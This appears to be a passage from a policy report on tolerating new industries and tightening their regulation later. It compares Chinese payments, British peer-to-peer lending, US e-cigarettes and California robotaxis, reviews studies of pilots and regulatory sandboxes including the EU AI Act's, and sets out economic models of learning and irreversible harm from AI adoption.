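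These sums are small even relative to Britain's much smaller market. Chen and colleagues put British peer-to-peer lending at $6.4 billion in 2018, so Lendy's £152 million (about $190 million) was about 3 per cent of a year's lending. Including Britain's other failures would raise that share by a few percentage points at most. In China, the unpaid $115 billion was about 35 per cent of lending in 2017, the peak year in the same data.

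HKUST IEMS, a research institute in Hong Kong, attributes the better outcome in Britain and the United States to having a few large platforms that did not guarantee investors' principal, along with more professional investors and stricter regulation. British lending also grew more slowly, increasing eightfold between 2013 and 2017 while Chinese lending increased about sixtyfold.

British investors, however, did not get their money back quickly. By May 2023, Lendy's administrators had paid out about £39 million, a quarter of what investors were owed, based on the half-yearly figures in Alternative Credit Investor's *Lendy administrators still expecting recoveries from £60m of loans* (2023). The administrators' own fees had reached £5.9 million. The FCA refused to compensate lenders for the shortfall in Lendy's plan. Its handling of the failed platforms is still in dispute, and the Financial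 Regulators Complaints Commissioner (2026) reported in July that investigations into FundingSecure and Collateral were continuing. Zopa and Funding Circle, two of the largest platforms, have since closed their peer-to-peer lending to individual investors.

### E-cigarettes in the United States

E-cigarettes reached American shops in 2007, and by 2014 they were the tobacco product that teenagers used most. In August 2016 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) brought them under the tobacco law. A new product needed the agency's authorisation before sale, and its maker had to show that selling it was "appropriate for the protection of the public health". But the FDA chose not to enforce this requirement against products already on the market while their makers prepared applications. The trade publication CSP Daily News reported that in July 2017 the agency moved the deadline for those applications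 from 8 November 2018 to 8 August 2022.

The decision was easier to defend then than it is now, because teenage use had fallen from its earlier peak and e-cigarettes might help adults quit smoking. Then Juul, a small, high-nicotine device that looks like a USB stick, became popular in schools.

The annual National Youth Tobacco Survey records whether students have used a product in the past 30 days. By this measure, 1.5 per cent of high school students used e-cigarettes in 2011, 11.7 per cent in 2017 and 20.8 per cent in 2018 (Cullen, Ambrose and colleagues, 2018, *Notes from the Field*). Use rose to 27.5 per cent in 2019, or 4.1 million students, then fell to 19.6 per cent in 2020 (Wang, Neff and colleagues, 2020, *E-cigarette Use Among Middle and High School Students*). Among middle school students, it rose from 3.3 per cent in 2017 to 10.5 per cent in 2019. The rise between 2018 and 2019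 is less certain than the earlier rise because the survey moved from paper to electronic questionnaires in 2019 (Tam and Brouwer, 2021, *Comparison of e-cigarette use prevalence and frequency by smoking status among youth*).

In May 2019 a federal judge, Paul Grimm, ruled that the postponement was illegal. He found that it had contributed to the rise in teenage use and had given manufacturers "a holiday from meeting the obligations of the law" (quoted in the American Lung Association's *Federal Judge Rules FDA Acted Illegally in Delaying Required Review*). The postponement probably contributed less than his ruling suggests. Students answered the 2018 survey before the original deadline of 8 November 2018, so much of the rise would have happened even if the FDA had kept that deadline. The bigger mistake may have been the earlier decision to let manufacturers sell their products before applying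 for review.

Grimm gave manufacturers ten months to apply and let products with timely applications stay on sale for up to a year during review. After an extension, the deadline fell on 9 September 2020. Manufacturers applied for more than 6.5 million products, most of them e-cigarettes. In *Perspective*, Mitch Zeller, who ran the FDA's tobacco centre, reported that the agency had refused to consider about 4.5 million products from a single company because the applications lacked a proper environmental assessment (Zeller, 2021). It had also denied applications for 946,000 flavoured products because they lacked evidence that the products helped adult smokers enough to justify the risk to young people. Zeller acknowledged that the FDA could not take action against every illegal product.

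In February 2020, the FDA began to act against cartridges in flavours other than tobacco and menthol, but gave lower priority to disposable devices. The share of high school users who mainly used disposables rose from 2.4 per cent in 2019 to 26.5 per cent in 2020, though this shift started before the policy could have had much effect. By 2025, two-thirds of young users had a disposable (Park-Lee, Dutra and colleagues, 2026, *Tobacco product use among middle and high school students*).

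Overall use still kept falling. Jamal, Park-Lee and colleagues report in *Tobacco Product Use Among Middle and High School Students* that it was down to 7.8 per cent among high school students in 2024. Among middle and high school students together, it fell from 20 per cent in 2019 to 5.2 per cent in 2025. It is hard to say how much of this decline the FDA caused. Researchers carried out the 2020 survey between mid-January and mid-March, too early to reflect much of the February policy. In late 2019, Juul had also stopped selling its fruit and mint flavours, Congress had raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21, and an outbreak of lung injuries had frightened many users.

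The harm is only partly reversible, because nicotine is addictive and can damage the developing brain. In 2025, 41 per cent of the students still using e-cigarettes did so on at least 20 days a month, compared with 20 per cent of high school users in 2017. Casual users may have quit while addicted ones carried on.

The United States has since loosened its rules again. In May 2026 the FDA authorised fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes for the first time, despite concluding in its own memo that they were no better than tobacco-flavoured ones at helping smokers quit (Perrone, 2026, *FDA's e-cigarette authorization*). The approved devices check the user's age. The same month, the FDA issued guidelines that could let more unauthorised products onto the market, without the knowledge of senior officials in its tobacco centre (Associated Press, 2026, *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes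 and nicotine pouches*). In August an appeals court overturned denials covering more than 1.2 million flavoured products. The court thought the FDA's standard amounted to a "de facto ban" (Anderson, 2026, *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*).

### Robotaxis in California

California has regulated driverless taxis from the start. A company needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test cars with a safety driver, another to test them without one and a third to put them into regular service. It needs further permits from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers and charge fares. The DMV's testing rules took effect in 2014, and the department began accepting applications for tests without a driver in 2018. Companies must report any collision during testing within ten days.

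In 2022, cars belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, stalled in San Francisco streets and got in the way of fire engines. The commission nevertheless voted in August 2023 to let Cruise and Waymo, a rival owned by Google's parent company, charge for rides across the city at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV had the company halve its fleet.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said that it had learned of footage of the dragging from another agency, and that Cruise had not shown officials this footage when they first met. Cruise disputed the second claim. Cruise soon took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and General Motors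 stopped funding the service in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

Waymo kept its permits and expanded. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas, including the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. But its cars blocked junctions in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025, and in January 2026 one hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

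### What goes with bounded harm

The table sets out the four cases, along with five features that might explain why harm stayed bounded in some of them.

| | Chinese payments | British lending | US e-cigarettes | California robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance period | Early 2000s to 2010 | 2005 to 2014, then light rules to 2019 | 2007 to 2020 | None; permits since 2014 |
| First warning | Draft rules, 2005; misused funds, 2014 | FCA review, 2016 | Leading tobacco product among teenagers, 2014 | Blocked fire engines, 2022 |
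| Response delay | 5 years to licensing; over 4 from misuse to full reserve | 3 years | 5–6 years | Over a year; 22 days after the injury |
| Tool used to tighten | Licences, then full reserve | Investment cap, wind-down plans | Court deadline, product review, flavour enforcement | Permit suspension |
| Outcome | Three known shortfalls totalling 1.4 billion yuan | About £152 million owed at Lendy, a quarter repaid by 2023 | High school use 27.5% in 2019, 7.8% in 2024 | Cruise closed; Waymo expanded |
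| Known operators | Yes, once licensed | Yes | Some; many small makers | Yes |
| Revocable permit | From 2011 | From 2014 | Not for most products before 2020 | Yes |
| Data | Reports to the central bank | Reports to the FCA | Annual public survey | Collision reports |
| Growth | Very fast | Moderate | Fast | Slow at first |
| Can money repair the harm? | Yes | Yes, but slowly | Mostly no | Damage yes, serious injury only in part |

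Revocable permits best distinguish the cases that turned out better from those that turned out worse. Most Chinese lending platforms and American e-cigarettes spread before they needed permission, so governments had no permits to withdraw. In California, where robotaxis needed permits, the DMV stopped one company within weeks without restricting its competitor.

But suspending a permit works only if the harm ends when the activity does. Taking robotaxis off the road prevents them from hitting anyone else, whereas closing Lendy did not return the money it had already lent to property developers. AI services that run on a company's own computers resemble robotaxis in this respect because the company can switch them off, although harm they have already caused may remain. Open-weight models are more like e-cigarettes that have already been sold, because people who have downloaded them can keep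 using them.

Knowing who the operator is helps a regulator less than one might expect. Juul was famous and easy for the FDA to locate. Good data did not prevent the harm either. The United States had the best public data of the four cases, and its annual national survey showed teenage use more than doubling in two years, but nothing obliged the FDA to act when use reached a particular level. A regulator that relies on a company's own reports, as in the Cruise case, may also get an incomplete account when it most needs a full one.

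Slow growth could explain why British lending and the early robotaxis did limited harm, but Chinese payments grew very quickly without much harm. Fast growth seems dangerous mainly when the harm grows with the business, as it did with guaranteed loans and nicotine. Once payment companies had to hold full reserves, growth in payments no longer put more money at risk.

A mistake is less serious when money can repair the harm, but this has little effect on whether the mistake happens. China could have repaid its lenders but mostly has not.

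Four cases can't establish much of this. Five features that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways, and four cases cover at most four of them. The features also tend to occur together, because a permit system identifies the operators, makes them report data and often slows their growth, so nobody can tell from these cases which feature made the difference. Knowing how a case ended may also lead someone to judge its permits or data more favourably. The robotaxi case isn't over, since a software fault could still affect thousands of Waymo cars at once. In all four cases, the harm consisted of many separate incidents, such as a lost investment or a student's addiction. None involved a rare event that could do most of its damage at once, which is the kind of harm people most fear from AI.

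### Who resists tightening

A government that tolerates a business also gives it time to acquire money, customers and lawyers. On the day the FDA postponed its deadline, McDonald (2017) wrote in *Deeming Deadline Postponed to 2022*, on the vaping site Vaping360, that the extra years would give the industry "breathing room to work on a new legislative strategy". Two years later Judge Grimm found "purposeful avoidance by the industry" of the review requirement. According to the American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network, one of the groups that sued, he expected that without a deadline companies would "raise every roadblock" to keep selling.

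The users mattered at least as much as the companies. In court, the FDA argued against a short deadline partly because adults might go back to cigarettes if e-cigarettes suddenly disappeared, according to a case summary by the legal research service Midpage (2019). This concern was reasonable, but it would have carried far less weight in 2007, when hardly anyone depended on the products. The number of products was another obstacle. The FDA could have reviewed a few e-cigarettes before they went on sale, but instead it had to work through millions.

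Lendy's investors had a similar effect without lobbying anyone. The FCA told the House of Lords that refusing to authorise the firm in 2018 might have hurt consumers more than authorising it, because the plan to correct its problems might have stalled and a firm that couldn't trade might have been unable to pay redress. American regulators reasoned similarly when they kept insolvent savings-and-loan associations open in the 1980s. Each month of delay can be sensible by itself, since closing a firm exposes its losses at once, but the total delay may still be a mistake.

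Chinese payment firms resisted less. The full reserve requirement deprived them of interest on hundreds of billions of yuan, yet they complied within two years. The central bank raised the requirement gradually and left the profitable part of their business alone, and it had the power to cancel their licences. The firms also had little hope of defeating it in court. That makes the case a poor guide to the United States, where judges first forced the FDA to tighten e-cigarette regulation and later overturned many of its decisions.

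Cruise put up little resistance either, but it had few paying customers and San Francisco's officials already opposed it. Waymo would be harder to stop because hundreds of thousands of people now use its cars every week. California has never had to suspend a robotaxi service with so many passengers.

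## Statistical studies of pilots, sandboxes and supervision

Studies of hundreds of trials or thousands of firms can sometimes separate causes that four cases cannot. They do this by comparing groups that differ in one respect, such as firms near a regulator's office and firms far from it. Most of this research concerns Chinese policy and financial technology, and hardly any covers AI. It is relevant to AI mainly because it shows how far a government can trust what it learns from a trial.

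### How China chooses its trial sites

China tries out many policies in a few places before applying them nationally. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, collected 19,812 government documents and identified 633 of these trials between 1980 and 2020, in fields from farm insurance to carbon trading. About 54 per cent of the trials led to national policies.

For each trial, Wang and Yang compared the previous year's GDP per person in places that took part and places that did not. The trial sites were richer in 80.7 per cent of trials, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if officials had picked sites at random. China's planning agency says that sites should be representative, but the people choosing them have other motives. Local leaders who took part in a successful trial were 22 per cent more likely to be promoted, and ambitious leaders took part in more trials.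 When a new minister took office, provinces where the minister had once worked received 28.8 per cent more of that ministry's trials. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of the bias towards richer sites to motives like these.

Local officials also tried harder while a trial was running. Each additional trial raised a county's spending in the relevant field by about 5 per cent, compared with its spending in other fields and with counties outside the trial. Spending did not rise similarly when the rest of the country adopted the policy, so the trial results reflected the extra money and attention as well as the policy.

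The central government did not fully correct for such advantages. Wang and Yang tested this with windfalls from land sales, using only the part of a county's land revenue that depended on its terrain and on national interest rates, which are unrelated to a policy's merits. If a county's land revenue doubled during a trial, the policy was 2.9 percentage points more likely to be adopted nationally.

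After national roll-out, the policies' average effect on local growth was 74 per cent smaller than in the trials. A policy that seemed to add 1 percentage point to growth at the trial sites would add about a quarter of a point elsewhere. Part of this drop would happen even with unbiased trials, because governments adopt the policies with the best results and some of those results are luck. But a biased choice of sites can also hide the harm a policy does to some places. In a trial that put counties directly under provincial control of their finances, richer counties gained and poorer ones lost. Wang and Yang estimate that the gains and losses would have cancelled out nationally.

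The study is a limited guide to safety because it measures economic growth and can't show whether trials conceal harm to the same degree. It also leaves out local experiments that the central government never endorsed, and it doesn't compare trials with having no trials, so a biased trial could still be much better than none. The number of new trials in China peaked at 76 in 2013 and had nearly halved by 2020. Luo, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, find that a turn towards central control after 2013 reduced local adaptation.

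An AI trial would be prone to the same errors if the developer chose the participating hospitals or schools and sent its best engineers to help them.

### Whether nearby regulators prevent collapses

Enough platforms from China's lending boom failed for researchers to study whether supervision made a difference. In *Monitoring Fintech Firms*, Chen, Hu and Zhang (2023) assembled 18,044 yearly observations of platforms from 2007 to 2019 and measured the drive from each platform to the local regulator's office. A 10 per cent longer drive was associated with a 10.2 per cent higher likelihood of collapse.

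This could simply mean that swindlers rent offices far from the regulator. To rule that out, Chen, Hu and Zhang looked for platforms that had stayed put while their distance from the regulator changed. On 1 October 2016 the Hangzhou government and the city's financial regulator moved to a new office, and some platforms were then farther away.

They then used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the collapse rate rose from 20 to 35 per cent among the platforms the regulator had moved away from, and from 20 to 28 per cent among platforms in other cities. The first group's rate would probably have risen by 8 points anyway, so the estimated effect of the move is the remaining 7 points. The method works only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. In the real data, collapses rose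 significantly more among the Hangzhou platforms.

The comparison is weak because every platform in the comparison group was in another city. Anything else that hurt Hangzhou's platforms after October 2016 would look like an effect of distance, and the national rules of that August may have affected some cities more than others. Comparing Hangzhou platforms that ended up farther from the regulator with those that ended up closer would have been more convincing. A second test used new subway stations, which made it easier for officials to visit. Collapses fell among platforms within a kilometre of a new station, but a subway also brings in customers, which could explain the fall. The two tests have different flaws, but both suggest that platforms collapse less often when officials can reach them more easily.

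The size of the effect is harder to believe. Taken literally, it means doubling the drive roughly doubles the likelihood of collapse. An average platform already had about a 29 per cent chance of collapsing in any year, since 5,285 platforms collapsed over those 18,044 observations.

Chen, Hu and Zhang explain the effect of distance by noting that local leaders visited distant platforms less often. Distance mattered less in cities that spent more on financial supervision, and after August 2016, when the government made clear who was responsible for the platforms. More distant platforms were more likely to end in fraud and less likely to close in an orderly way. An AI regulator doesn't need to travel to inspect a company, but inspection still requires staff and access to the company's systems, which the company may not want to give.

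### What state backing told investors

Some lending platforms belonged partly to state-owned companies. *Government Affiliation and Peer-To-Peer Lending Platforms in China* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2021) uses weekly transactions for 1,593 platforms and survival records for more than 5,000. State-affiliated platforms were 87.2 per cent less likely to fail. They also did more than twice as much business, although the interest rates they paid investors were about 2 percentage points lower.

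Platforms with state involvement may have been safer because state companies picked better platforms to begin with, rather than because state involvement made them safer. Jiang and colleagues partly tested this by studying platforms that falsely claimed a state owner. These platforms otherwise resembled ordinary private ones, but they attracted significantly more investors and money, and their business deteriorated after the false claims were exposed, so investors were responding at least partly to the claim of state ownership.

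That test explains the extra business better than it explains the survival rate. A platform might survive because investors trust it and keep lending, because its owner would rescue it, or because its managers are honest, and the data can't separate these causes. The records also stop in 2018, just as the industry began its worst contraction, so they don't show how well state backing held up in the crisis.

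Jiang and colleagues attribute 40 per cent of closures to fraud, compared with about a quarter in Huang's breakdown, 18 per cent to poor performance, and the rest to unknown causes. With so many unknowns, either figure could be far from the true share, and a regulator studying the industry afterwards would struggle to say what went wrong in much of it.

### Borrowing around the mortgage rules

A lightly regulated activity can also weaken the rules on another activity. In November 2013, 11 Chinese cities, including Beijing and Shanghai, tried to slow the rise in house prices by raising the minimum down-payment on a second home from 60 to 70 per cent of its value. Someone buying a second home worth 1 million yuan then needed another 100,000 yuan in cash, which they could borrow from a lending platform.

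Braggion, Manconi and Zhu (2019), in *Can Technology Undermine Macroprudential Regulation?*, examined every loan on RenrenDai, a large lending platform. In the first half of 2014, loan applications grew by 50 per cent in the cities that had tightened their rules and by 16 per cent elsewhere. Braggion and colleagues compared loans that the same lender made at the same time to borrowers in different cities, to check that lenders had not simply become more generous. They estimate that the extra lending covered about 35 per cent of the increase in down-payments in the largest cities and 70 to 100 per cent in some smaller ones.

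Default rates rose by about 45 per cent from their earlier level, but lenders did not charge more or screen borrowers more carefully. House prices in the 11 cities kept rising as fast as elsewhere. An earlier tightening in 2005, before such platforms were widely available, had slowed price growth.

The main weakness is that cities decided whether to tighten, and those with the hottest property markets were probably keener to do so. Demand for all kinds of credit might have grown faster there anyway. But a general boom in those cities would not explain why the pattern reversed when the government loosened the limits in 2015 and 2016. Braggion and colleagues infer how borrowers used the money from where and when they applied for it.

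A trial of RenrenDai alone would not have revealed this problem, because its customers got their loans and most repaid them. The damage was to a housing policy run by other officials.

### Britain's financial sandbox

The best-studied sandbox is that of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) tracks British financial technology firms from 2014 to 2019, when 118 firms entered the sandbox in five groups. The FCA chooses promising firms, so comparing them with ordinary start-ups would overstate the sandbox's effect. The paper instead compares firms that had already entered with firms that would enter later. Entry increased the capital a firm raised by about 15 per cent, or $700,000, and made it 50 per cent more likely to raise any.

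The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), adds that sandbox firms survived longer and patented more. But Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, disagree about the cause. They found that sandbox firms did better than matched firms outside the sandbox, but did not improve significantly after taking part. Their two tests included only 46 and 38 sandbox firms, so they could easily have missed a real improvement. They also found that when one firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in the same industry and raised more money.

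The two results may conflict less than they appear to. Cornelli and colleagues found that funding rose most in the first six months after entry, with little increase by the end of the first year. This suggests that investors treat acceptance as a seal of approval, which would be valuable because the regulator rejects most applicants. It had accepted 172 of 629 applications by the end of 2023, according to the FCA's *10 Year Anniversary* report.

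None of these studies measured harm avoided. Cornelli and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was too early to evaluate effects on consumers or financial stability, and survival and patents still measure what firms gained. The regulator's early review, the *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*, describes how case officers make firms build in safeguards, but a safeguard's existence doesn't show that it prevented a loss. To measure avoided harm, researchers would need to compare complaints, losses and compensation among customers of sandbox firms with those among customers of similar firms outside. The Chinese study of regulators' distance comes closer because it counts collapses.

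The evidence that regulators learn from sandboxes is slightly better. *Do Regulatory Sandboxes Impact Financial Inclusion?* reports a survey by CGAP, a group that works on access to finance for poor people, in which half of the responding regulators had changed their rules in connection with sandbox tests or similar schemes. The survey does not establish whether the new rules were better or whether the regulators would have made the changes anyway.

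### AI sandboxes in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act requires every member state to set up an AI sandbox or join one. A company can use it to develop, train and test an AI system before selling it, for a limited time and under a plan agreed with the authority. Tests may include real-world use. For example, an employer's tool for ranking job applicants could run on real applications while officials checked its error rates, its records and whether staff could overrule it. Participation is voluntary and not limited to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Companies remain liable for damage they cause to others, but authorities will not fine them for breaching the Act if they follow the plan and the official guidance in good faith.

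The EU AI Act's sandboxes are designed to provide some of the learning that financial sandboxes often lack. *Testbed Europe* (2026), on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, notes that the Act lists "evidence-based regulatory learning" among the sandboxes' purposes. Authorities must report the lessons and, where relevant, recommend changes to the Act.

There is little to report so far. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, cites an August 2025 count in which only Spain had a working sandbox and 16 countries had announced no plans. Spain's sandbox took in 12 high-risk systems, and the Spanish authority drew on the experience to write guidelines on complying with the Act, which it published in December 2025. Countries originally had until 2 August 2026 to get their sandboxes running, but an amendment that came into force a few days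 before the deadline gave them another year. The amendment also provided for an EU-level sandbox at the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator.

On 4 December 2026, member states agreed common principles for sandboxes in all industries, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The principles take the form of a recommendation, which is not binding (Divissenko, *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, 2026).

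The same July amendment postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Companies in a sandbox are therefore preparing for rules that do not yet apply to them. This is a sensible use of a trial because officials can learn which requirements are unclear or unworkable before anyone has to obey them.

The participants are unlikely to be typical, though. Wang and Yang found that Chinese trials were less representative when local governments could volunteer than when the central government assigned the sites. European companies also volunteer for sandboxes, and a company with something to hide has little reason to let officials examine it. Marcelin adds that companies may choose the country with the least demanding sandbox.

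### Waivers and the US SANDBOX Act

The proposed SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in the United States in September 2025, would rely more heavily on relaxing rules. An AI company could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to have federal agencies waive or modify regulations that hindered it. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it up to a total of ten years.

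The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objects in a fact sheet that there is little evidence that financial sandboxes have achieved their goals or helped anyone besides the firms in them. It also doubts how much regulators can learn from unrepresentative participants. On this view, a waiver scheme gives up a known protection in exchange for information regulators may never get, and ten years is a long time for an experiment.

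Cruz and other supporters reply that sandbox applicants would have to describe the risks of their product and how they would reduce them, and would still have to obey every law that had not been waived. Congress would receive regular reports on the waivers and could use them to identify outdated regulations.

The reply is stronger against the charge of lawlessness than against the charge about evidence. A report that agencies waived a rule 40 times shows that companies found the rule inconvenient, but not whether it protected anyone. To learn that, Congress would need to compare how often people were harmed under the waiver and under the rule. An agency could require that information as a condition of each waiver. If it also published the results, the scheme could produce more evidence than the British sandbox has. The supporters are also right that outdated rules have costs that nobody measures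 while everyone obeys the rules.

### Rare harms and harms that need scale

Pilots are good at finding common problems. A few hundred users are enough to show that a product confuses people, that staff ignore its warnings or that a rule makes no sense for it. A trial of that size can easily miss a rare harm. Suppose a product seriously injures 1 user in 10,000 and a sandbox admits 1,000 users. The chance that the trial produces no serious injuries is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90 per cent. If 100 million people then use the product, it will seriously injure about 10,000 of them.

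The same arithmetic shows how large a trial must be. If each user suffers the harm with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* users is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is roughly 3/*p*. A regulator therefore needs about 30,000 users with no cases to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. For a rate below 1 in a million, it needs about 3 million users, which would make the sandbox nearly as large as the market.

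Even this assumes that users' risks are independent. That is often false for software, because a faulty update can reach every customer on the same day. Thousands of people using one AI model may therefore provide little more than a single observation of how it fails. The trial users must also resemble later ones, and a small supervised test probably attracts few of the criminals who will look for ways to misuse a popular product.

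Other harms appear only when an activity is large. A few home buyers borrowing their down-payments would not have moved Chinese house prices. If Gu and colleagues' model of guarantees is right, a trial with ten lending platforms would have found only honest matching services.

Harms that develop slowly are also hard to detect. Firms in the British sandbox submit a final report after about six months and leave, often to apply for permanent authorisation. Researchers will detect a problem that takes two years to develop, or that begins when a firm has a hundred times as many customers, only if someone is still collecting data by then.

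## Economic models of learning and irreversible harm

A trial can miss a rare disaster, so a government can't decide from experiments alone how much risk to take in order to learn. Economists have tried to work this out with models. They make assumptions about how dangerous a technology might be, how people find out about the danger and what they can undo, then derive the best policy from those assumptions. The models below can't show that their assumptions hold for AI, but they do show which facts the decision depends on, and regulators could check some of those facts.

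### The option value of waiting

The basic idea comes from conservation. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers a wild area that could be developed but never restored. People may learn in a few years that they value the wilderness more than they expected. If the government has left the area alone, it can still choose then whether to develop it. Keeping that choice open has value even to a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

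The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) compares it with a theory of business investment. In that theory, a firm that can't recover the cost of a factory may do better to wait until there is less uncertainty, even if the factory looks profitable today.

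Waiting has this value only if it produces information. With learning by waiting, information arrives over time regardless of how widely the technology is used, perhaps because researchers study it in laboratories. With learning by doing, information comes only from using the technology or scaling it up. Much of the disagreement between the models is about which kind of learning applies to AI.

### A worked example

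Suppose a new technology is dangerous with probability 0.1. In each of two periods, full deployment gives society +1 if the technology is safe and −6 if it is dangerous. People learn whether it is dangerous after the first period, and the two periods count equally. Full deployment without that knowledge gives society an expected payoff of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−6) = 0.3 per period.

| What people assume | First-period choice | Value in period 1 | Value in period 2 | Total |
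|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time reveals the truth; deployment is reversible | Deploy | 0.3 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 1.2 |
| | Wait | 0 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Time reveals the truth; deployment is irreversible | Deploy | 0.3 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−6) = 0.3 | 0.6 |
| | Wait | 0 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only use reveals the truth; deployment is irreversible | Wait | 0 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−6) = 0.3 | 0.3 |
| | Deploy fully | 0.3 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−6) = 0.3 | 0.6 |
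| | Deploy at one-tenth scale | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.6) = 0.84 | 0.87 |
| As above, but harm does not shrink with scale | Deploy at one-tenth scale | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−6) = −0.51 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−6) = 0.3 | −0.21 |

If people can withdraw the technology, they should deploy it at once, because they collect the first period's expected gain and can stop if the news is bad. This is how supporters of tolerate-then-tighten regulation hope it will work. If people can't withdraw the technology, bad news comes too late to help those who deployed it, so waiting is the better choice. Waiting is worth 0.9, but it would be worth only 0.3 to someone who learned nothing in the meantime, so its option value is 0.6.

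Waiting loses its advantage when people can learn whether a technology is dangerous only by using it, because a government that waits knows no more in the second period than in the first. A small trial then does best. Even if the technology turns out to be dangerous and the trial can't be undone, society is stuck with only a tenth of the harm that full adoption would cause. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, noted that some conclusions of the early theory change when people can choose partial development instead of all or none.

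The result in the first row depends on the government stopping the technology as soon as it learns of the danger. If stopping takes a fraction *f* of the second period, the value of deploying falls to 1.2 − 0.6*f*, which is less than the value of waiting once *f* exceeds one half. A long delay can therefore make a reversible technology almost as risky as an irreversible one.

The trial's value also depends on how likely it is to detect the danger. If a trial of a dangerous technology would reveal the danger with probability *r*, the expected value of running the trial is 0.33 + 0.54*r*. This is 0.87 when *r* is 1, but only 0.6 when *r* is one half, the same as full deployment. In this example, a trial that is more likely than not to miss the danger is worse than deploying everywhere immediately, because it gives up most of the first period's benefit for too little information.

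### Why adoption might need to be slow

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extends the idea of waiting to a whole economy. In the model, many sectors use an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. A disaster may or may not be coming. If it comes, the new technology does more harm than good wherever it is used, and some sectors can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, and this learning happens at the same rate however many sectors have switched.

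A planner who wants the best outcome for society compares the gain from switching a sector now with the risk of getting stuck. In the version where the new technology suits every sector equally well, the planner should switch a sector when

*Q*<sub>N</sub> − *Q*<sub>O</sub> > *μλη* × [*Q*<sub>O</sub>/(*ρ* − *g*<sub>O</sub>) + (*δ* − 1)*Q*<sub>N</sub>/(*ρ* − *g*<sub>N</sub>)].

*Q*<sub>N</sub> and *Q*<sub>O</sub> are the output of the new and old technologies, which grow at rates *g*<sub>N</sub> and *g*<sub>O</sub>. The left side is this year's gain. On the right, *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would strike, and *η* is the probability that the sector can't switch back. The bracket is the loss from then on if the sector can't switch back, which is the output of the old technology plus the net damage from the new one. *δ* is the damage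 as a multiple of the new technology's output, and *ρ* is society's discount rate.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's main example, the probability of a disaster starts at 20 per cent. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half the sectors using the technology can't switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the discount rate is 4 per cent. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

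A better technology should spread more slowly because the damage it can do grows with its abilities. A loss that grows by 2.6 per cent a year, discounted at 4 per cent, adds up to about 71 times the first year's loss, and at 3.8 per cent growth it adds up to 500 times. The benefits of a fast-growing technology also lie mostly in the far future, so a few years' delay loses relatively little of their value. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

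In the example behind the 40- and 60-year figures, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so nobody loses anything at first by waiting. Putting the example's numbers into the formula gives a wait of about 18 years before any sector should switch in the slow-growth case, and about nine in the fast-growth case. The faster-growing technology starts to spread sooner but finishes spreading later. AI that is already much more productive than what it replaces would justify an earlier start. Acemoglu and Lensman warn that the right values of these parameters are hugely uncertain.

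Acemoglu and Lensman's policy results depend less on the particular numbers. A firm that bears only part of the damage will adopt too early, and firms may also adopt in the wrong order. For instance, AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company, so a harmful use may come first. A tax on using the technology can correct this if the government sets a separate rate for each sector. A single rate slows adoption in every sector but can't change the order. The government can also change the order by letting low-damage sectors adopt freely and barring the others until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman call this rule a regulatory sandbox, but it is a temporary ban on some uses and involves no supervised trial.

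### When only use reveals the harm

The case for delay depends heavily on the assumption that people learn by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, still considers irreversible harm but assumes that people learn by doing. If a technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. Adoption by a tenth of the economy gives a 10 per cent chance of detection, and full adoption makes detection certain.

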